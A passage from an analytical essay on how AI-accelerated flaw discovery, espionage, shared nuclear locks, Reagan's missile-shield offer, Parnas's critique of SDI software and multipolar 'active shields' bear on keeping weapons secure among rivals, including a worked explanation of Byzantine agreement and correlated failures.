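Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that the security firm VulnCheck had examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. It counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent had therefore been fixed, far below one half. This figure can't be treated as *f*, because many of the reports may have been recent and attackers may not have found the same flaws. But it suggests that finding flaws is no longer the main bottleneck. Large companies can fix flaws faster. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year.

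According to Clubic, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and attackers still exploited only about 1.4 per cent of them. Attackers therefore exploited about twice as many flaws as in 2025, or roughly 1,400.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI agents since September. According to CyberScoop, the agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and thought that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. This is encouraging for ordinary businesses but weaker evidence about nuclear controls, because a state with a hidden exploit for a rival's missiles would avoid using it where the agency might see it.

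So far the evidence fits the early stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, at least for software with few people to maintain it. Weapon software may stay at that stage longer, since engineers have to test every repair before installing it. But its owners can keep it small and formally verify the most important parts, which leaves fewer flaws to find.

Better searching also makes it harder to keep an exploit in reserve. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 exploits and estimated that they lasted almost seven years on average, and that outsiders found about 6 per cent of the underlying flaws each year. If AI raised that rate to 50 per cent, an exploit would have about a 3 per cent chance of going undiscovered for five years. A state that planned to disable a rival's controls in a crisis would then have to keep replacing its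 exploits, and could be less sure that they would work.

### Spies

Cold War rivals with equal technical skill still obtained each other's secrets by recruiting insiders, which did not require a better computer. While the Walker ring was selling American keys, Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar bureau, was photographing secret documents for the CIA. Barry Royden's *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (2003) recounts that Tolkachev, like Walker, approached the other side himself. The KGB arrested him in June 1985, weeks after the FBI arrested Walker.

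The risk of betrayal depends heavily on how many people know a secret. Suppose each of them has a one in 10,000 chance of betraying it in a given year. If 1,000 people know it, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will betray it within ten years. If only 20 know it, the chance is about 2 per cent. A state can reduce the number by letting machines handle more of its secrets, but it then has to worry that someone has tampered with the machines. Automation also removes the people who might refuse a terrible order. Gubrud pointed out that a fully automated military would carry out its orders without resistance.

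### Designs and short-lived keys

A weapon's design is hard to keep from an equally capable rival, who can steal it or work it out. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in August 1949. David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. Perfect security at Los Alamos might therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb by only two or three years.

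However skilled, a rival cannot deduce a randomly chosen key before anybody has used it. The owner can also replace a key quickly, which is the advantage behind Kerckhoffs's principle.

| Secret | Could an equal work it out without a spy? | What the owner can do if it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Random key or control code | No, if the cipher or lock is sound | Replace it, often within a day |
| Position of a submarine | Perhaps, by searching | Move the submarine |
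| Exploit for a rival's software | Yes | Look for another flaw |
| Design of a weapon | Yes, probably within years | Design another weapon |
| Mathematical shortcut against a cipher | Yes | Nothing, because anyone can now use it |

Daily key changes did not stop Walker, because he could copy the key lists in advance. Modern systems often avoid this weakness by creating a new key at both ends for each conversation and erasing it afterwards. There is then no key list to copy, and a thief who breaks in later cannot decipher recordings of earlier conversations.

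But the two ends usually create that key with public-key cryptography, often with the 256-bit elliptic curves that may now be in doubt. A key delivered by hand avoids this risk but gives a spy something to copy. A cautious state can use both methods and mix the two secrets, so that a rival would have to recruit a spy and also find a mathematical shortcut to read the messages. Engineers already combine elliptic curves with ML-KEM for much the same reason, and Valsorda notes that the NSA, which previously advised against such combinations, now allows them.

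## Defences that rivals would share or run together

If a state can't keep a design from an equally capable rival for long, it needs defences that still work when the rival knows how they operate. Kerckhoffs set this requirement for ciphers. Some strategists and engineers have gone further, proposing to give the rival the design or even let it run part of the system.

### Helping a rival lock its weapons

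Coded locks on nuclear weapons are the easiest defence for rivals to share. Neither state gains if a mutinous colonel or a terrorist fires one of the other's weapons, so each has good reason to want its rival's locks to work. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks, called permissive action links (PALs), for the nuclear weapons in NATO. Six months later the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, discussed them in a public speech, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt something similar. American officials later offered design details to other nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, which declined in 1971.

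The United States gave up little by explaining the principle of the lock, because a Soviet spy who understood it still wouldn't know the code. It would have given up more by explaining how to prevent a bypass, because preventing one depends on how the lock and the weapon fit together.

The US government debated helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons at least twice, after the country's first nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis, 2007) quotes a New York Times account of the arguments. Many of the government's nuclear experts wanted to share permissive action links (PALs) because they thought Pakistan's arsenal was among the most vulnerable to terrorists. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that this would break American law and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping a state to make or acquire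 nuclear weapons unless it had tested one before 1967. Pakistan, unlike the Soviet Union and France, had not.

The treaty cannot have been the only obstacle, because the Clinton administration decided against sharing PALs with China, which had also tested a weapon before 1967. In both cases officials worried about revealing too much about American weapons. Pakistan suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch". Even if the United States had truthfully denied this, Pakistan would have had no good way to check.

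Most of these objections apply more to sharing the equipment than to sharing the idea behind it. After Pakistan's military coup in 1999, a friend of Lewis's argued that the United States should declassify basic information about PALs. Pakistan could then have built its own locks without foreign parts, though it would have had to work out for itself how to stop someone bypassing them.

The help Pakistan did receive was much simpler. The Center for American Progress, a Washington research group, lists fences, intrusion detectors, night-vision goggles and helicopters, reportedly from a secret $100 million programme. It also mentions rumours in 2003 that Pakistan had received PALs. Pakistan denied the rumours, and the New York Times account supports the denial.

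Better locks can also make a state more willing to disperse its weapons. American generals came to accept PALs because the locks let them disperse weapons in times of tension and still control their use. If Pakistan had fitted similar locks and then dispersed its weapons, they would have been less likely to go off without orders but harder to guard against theft, and India might have mistaken the dispersal for preparations to attack. Both countries would be safer if the weapons stayed in storage, so a donor might reasonably ask Pakistan to promise to keep them there before sharing the locks.

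### Reagan's offer to share a missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), looked for ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly with weapons in space.

A missile shield alarms a rival far more than a lock does. If the shield stops 90 per cent of warheads and the rival fires 1,000, 100 get through, which is still a catastrophe. But if the shield's owner attacks first and destroys all but 50 of the rival's warheads, only five get through. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had raised this danger, and Reagan tried to answer it by offering to share the shield.

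The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records an exchange between Reagan and Gorbachev at Reykjavik on 11 October 1986. Reagan offered a treaty that would commit the United States to share "the benefits of strategic defense" as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev said he could not take this seriously, because the Americans would not give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or "even milk factories". Reagan said he would give up the strategic defence project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

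The talks collapsed the next day. According to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks*, a Russian record, the two leaders had discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons within ten years. Gorbachev insisted that SDI tests stay in the laboratory for those ten years, and Reagan refused.

Gorbachev had good reason to discount Reagan's offer even if it was sincere. Under the American proposal neither side could deploy a shield for ten years, so a later president would have had to keep the promise, and by then the Soviet Union would have given up its missiles.

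It was also unclear what sharing "the benefits" meant. The United States could have handed over the design, supplied finished equipment or merely promised to shoot down missiles aimed at the Soviet Union. Only the design would have freed the Soviet Union from depending on American goodwill, but the design would also have taught Soviet engineers the most about defeating the shield.

A missile shield has to distinguish warheads from decoys, such as balloons. If it does this by temperature, a rival who knows this can put a heater in the balloon. Some differences are harder to fake. Air slows a light balloon much sooner than a warhead, and a decoy heavy enough to keep up takes up weight that the missile could have used for another warhead. A shield that relied on this difference might still work after its design was published, as a good cipher does, but it would have to wait until the warheads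 reached the atmosphere, when little time remained to intercept them.

### Software that nobody could test

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising SDI on computing. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained why he thought nobody could trust the software that would run the missile defence system. He did not object to military work and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

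An engineer can be fairly sure that a bridge that holds ten tonnes and twenty will also hold fifteen, but a small change in a program's input can make it behave in a way that nobody has tested. Programmers therefore find many of their mistakes by using a program in real conditions. Parnas recalled helicopters taking programmers out to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks from Vietnam. The first realistic test of SDI would be a nuclear attack, which would end before anyone could correct the program.

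Parnas did not think mathematical proof would help. He had only seen proofs of programs with fewer than 500 lines, though the much longer seL4 kernel has since been proved correct. His other objection, which has lasted better, was that nobody could write a reliable specification to prove the program against, because the enemy might change its decoys on the day of battle. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

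Other computer scientists replied that no law of their subject made such software impossible. That is true, but Parnas's complaint was that nobody would have grounds to rely on the software, even if it happened to work. James Offutt, a naval officer in the SDI office, admitted that existing methods would probably not be reliable enough and hoped that computer simulation would allow realistic tests. GAO's *SDI Needs Stable Design and Adequate Testing* later confirmed that much of the evidence for the shield's first phase could come only from simulation and modelling. But programmers who guess wrong about Soviet decoys may build the same mistake into both the shield and the simulator, so the shield would pass its simulated tests despite the mistake.

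The panel that Parnas had left, later known as the Eastport Study Group, made a better recommendation, which was to design the shield's software and overall layout together so that the layout kept the software manageable. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* similarly argued for decentralized control. If small groups of weapons can fight on their own, engineers can test one group at a time, and a failure in one need not disable the others.

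But decentralization makes the shield less efficient. If 100 interceptors each picked one of 100 warheads at random, about 37 would have nothing aimed at them. Testing each group separately also doesn't test the programmers' assumptions about the enemy, which every group may share.

Congress's technical advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, were not persuaded. In May 1988, after almost two years of study, they published *SDI* (1988). The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported their conclusion that the shield would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time the country needed it. The United States never built the full shield, so this prediction was never tested. Parnas's argument seems very strong against Reagan's original goal of making missiles obsolete, but weaker against a modest defence that would be useful even if it sometimes failed.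 Gorbachev would have needed the ambitious version, because he would have been giving up his missiles in return for it.

### A shield with many owners

Also in 1986, the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields" in his book *Engines of Creation*. These automatic defences would hunt down tiny self-copying machines, much as white blood cells hunt germs.

In the Foresight Institute's chapter *Defend Against Physical Threats*, Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson warn that cheap biotechnology, robots and nanotechnology could let a few people kill enormous numbers. But they also fear a world government powerful enough to prevent this, because everyone would suffer if it made a terrible mistake or the wrong people took control of it. They therefore want a "multipolar" shield, whose parts belong to different parties that distrust and watch one another.

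Sensors would monitor laboratories and other places where someone might make a weapon. They would keep their data encrypted and reveal only what met criteria that all parties had agreed in advance, as a bomb-sniffing dog reveals only whether a bag contains explosives. Robots would then stop the dangerous activity. Every party would know the rules and the software. If one party's robots attacked without justification, the others would shut them down together.

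Duettmann, Miller and Peterson acknowledge that leaks would be harder to police than attacks, because the other parties can see a robot open fire but not a sensor quietly passing its data to its owner. The three also have no complete answer to false reports, since encryption protects a sensor's reading on its way to the other parties but cannot show that the reading was true.

One paper cites the sharing of nuclear safeguards as a precedent for opening the design to everyone, and says that the United States "unconditionally offered" these safeguards to other nuclear powers. That claim is overstated, because the United States refused to share them with China and Pakistan.

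### How many traitors a group can outvote

The honest members of such a shield have to agree on who is misbehaving, even though traitors can tell different members different things. In 1980 the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that, without signed messages, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to reach agreement despite *f* traitors. So a group of four can tolerate one traitor, and a group of seven can tolerate two.

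Three members are not enough. Suppose Ann sends an order to Bob and Carol, who then compare what they heard. The honest members must all do the same thing, and if Ann is honest, they must follow her order. Bob hears "fire" from Ann, but Carol tells him that Ann said "hold". Either Ann gave them different orders or Carol is lying, and Bob cannot tell which. He has to fire, because Ann may be honest. But if Ann is the traitor and did tell Carol to hold, Carol has to hold for the same reason, and the two honest members do opposite things.

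Adding a fourth member, Dan, solves the problem. Ann sends her order to the other three, and each repeats it to the other two and follows the majority of the three versions received. If Ann is honest and Dan lies, Bob and Carol each have two correct versions and one false one. If Ann is the traitor and says "fire" to two of them and "hold" to the third, all three receive two "fires" and one "hold", so they all fire.

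The argument that three members cannot tolerate one traitor also applies to larger groups. If 3*f* members could tolerate *f* traitors, then Ann, Bob and Carol could each act as *f* members and tolerate one traitor among themselves, which is impossible.

Digital signatures relax the limit. If Ann has to sign her orders, Carol can show Bob Ann's signed "hold", which Carol could not have forged. Bob then knows that Ann gave two different orders, so three members can tolerate one traitor. This works only if nobody steals a private key.

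The theorem covers reaching agreement but not enforcing it. Three members of a four-member shield might agree that the fourth had turned traitor and still lose to it if it owned most of the robots. Two secretly allied members would also count as two traitors, which is more than a four-member shield can tolerate.

### A flaw that every member shares

Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance of subverting each member of a four-member shield, and the chances are independent. The shield fails if the rival subverts two or more, which happens 1.4 per cent of the time. With seven members the rival needs three, and the chance falls to 0.4 per cent. But if every member uses the same chip, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it contains a backdoor, the rival has a 5 per cent chance of controlling all the members, however many there are.

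Parnas had made a similar point about SDI. He had seen software survive the failure of its parts only when, among other conditions, those failures were unlikely and independent. An attacker who finds a flaw that the parts share can make them all fail at once.

Having each party write its own software and make its own chips to a common specification gives some protection against shared faults, but the systems can still fail together. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs for a simple missile defence, each of which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. In a million tests, programs failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent, because several programmers made mistakes on the same parts of the problem. If the common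 specification itself contains a mistake, every party will copy it.

Different versions can also interfere with each other. The space shuttle had four computers running the same software and a fifth running software from another company, in case the first four shared a fault. In April 1981 a timing error kept the fifth from synchronizing with the others, and NASA postponed the shuttle's first flight by two days. Separate versions are still worth having, since a rival would need to find or plant several flaws instead of one. But multiplying the versions' failure rates together does not give a reliable estimate of the chance that they all fail.

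### Who switches it on first

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson want every party to deploy its part of the shield at the same time. They admit that one party might deploy first, and that fear of this could lead another to attack before the shield was ready, even if nobody wanted a war. They write, "We have no simple answer to this problem". Publishing the design in advance makes the problem worse, because every party can then start building as soon as the technology allows.

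Deploying the shield in small steps might help, since each step would give a cheat only a small advantage. The parties would have to verify every step, though, and nobody knows how to do that for very small machines. Even if the rivals deployed simultaneously, their machines would be mixed together, which Gubrud thought would make a surprise attack more tempting.

NATO's arrangements for sharing nuclear weapons with countries such as Germany, Italy and Turkey are a poor model for separate shields that keep each other in check, though the chapter suggests them as one. The United States keeps the codes to every bomb the allies carry. The allies can refuse to fly those bombs, but they have no comparable control over the rest of the American arsenal.

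The authors also admit to a "great fear that an active shield is itself a permanent military takeover". They would still build one, because they expect somebody to build automated surveillance and enforcement anyway, and think a system without internal controls would be worse. Their case depends heavily on that prediction, because if states could agree not to build such systems at all, an active shield would create the danger it was meant to contain.

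Their own example of a restrained system is discouraging. ThinThread, a prototype at the National Security Agency, would have kept data about individuals encrypted until a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections. A state that led the race to build an active shield would also choose whether to include such protections, and its rivals would have little influence over that choice.
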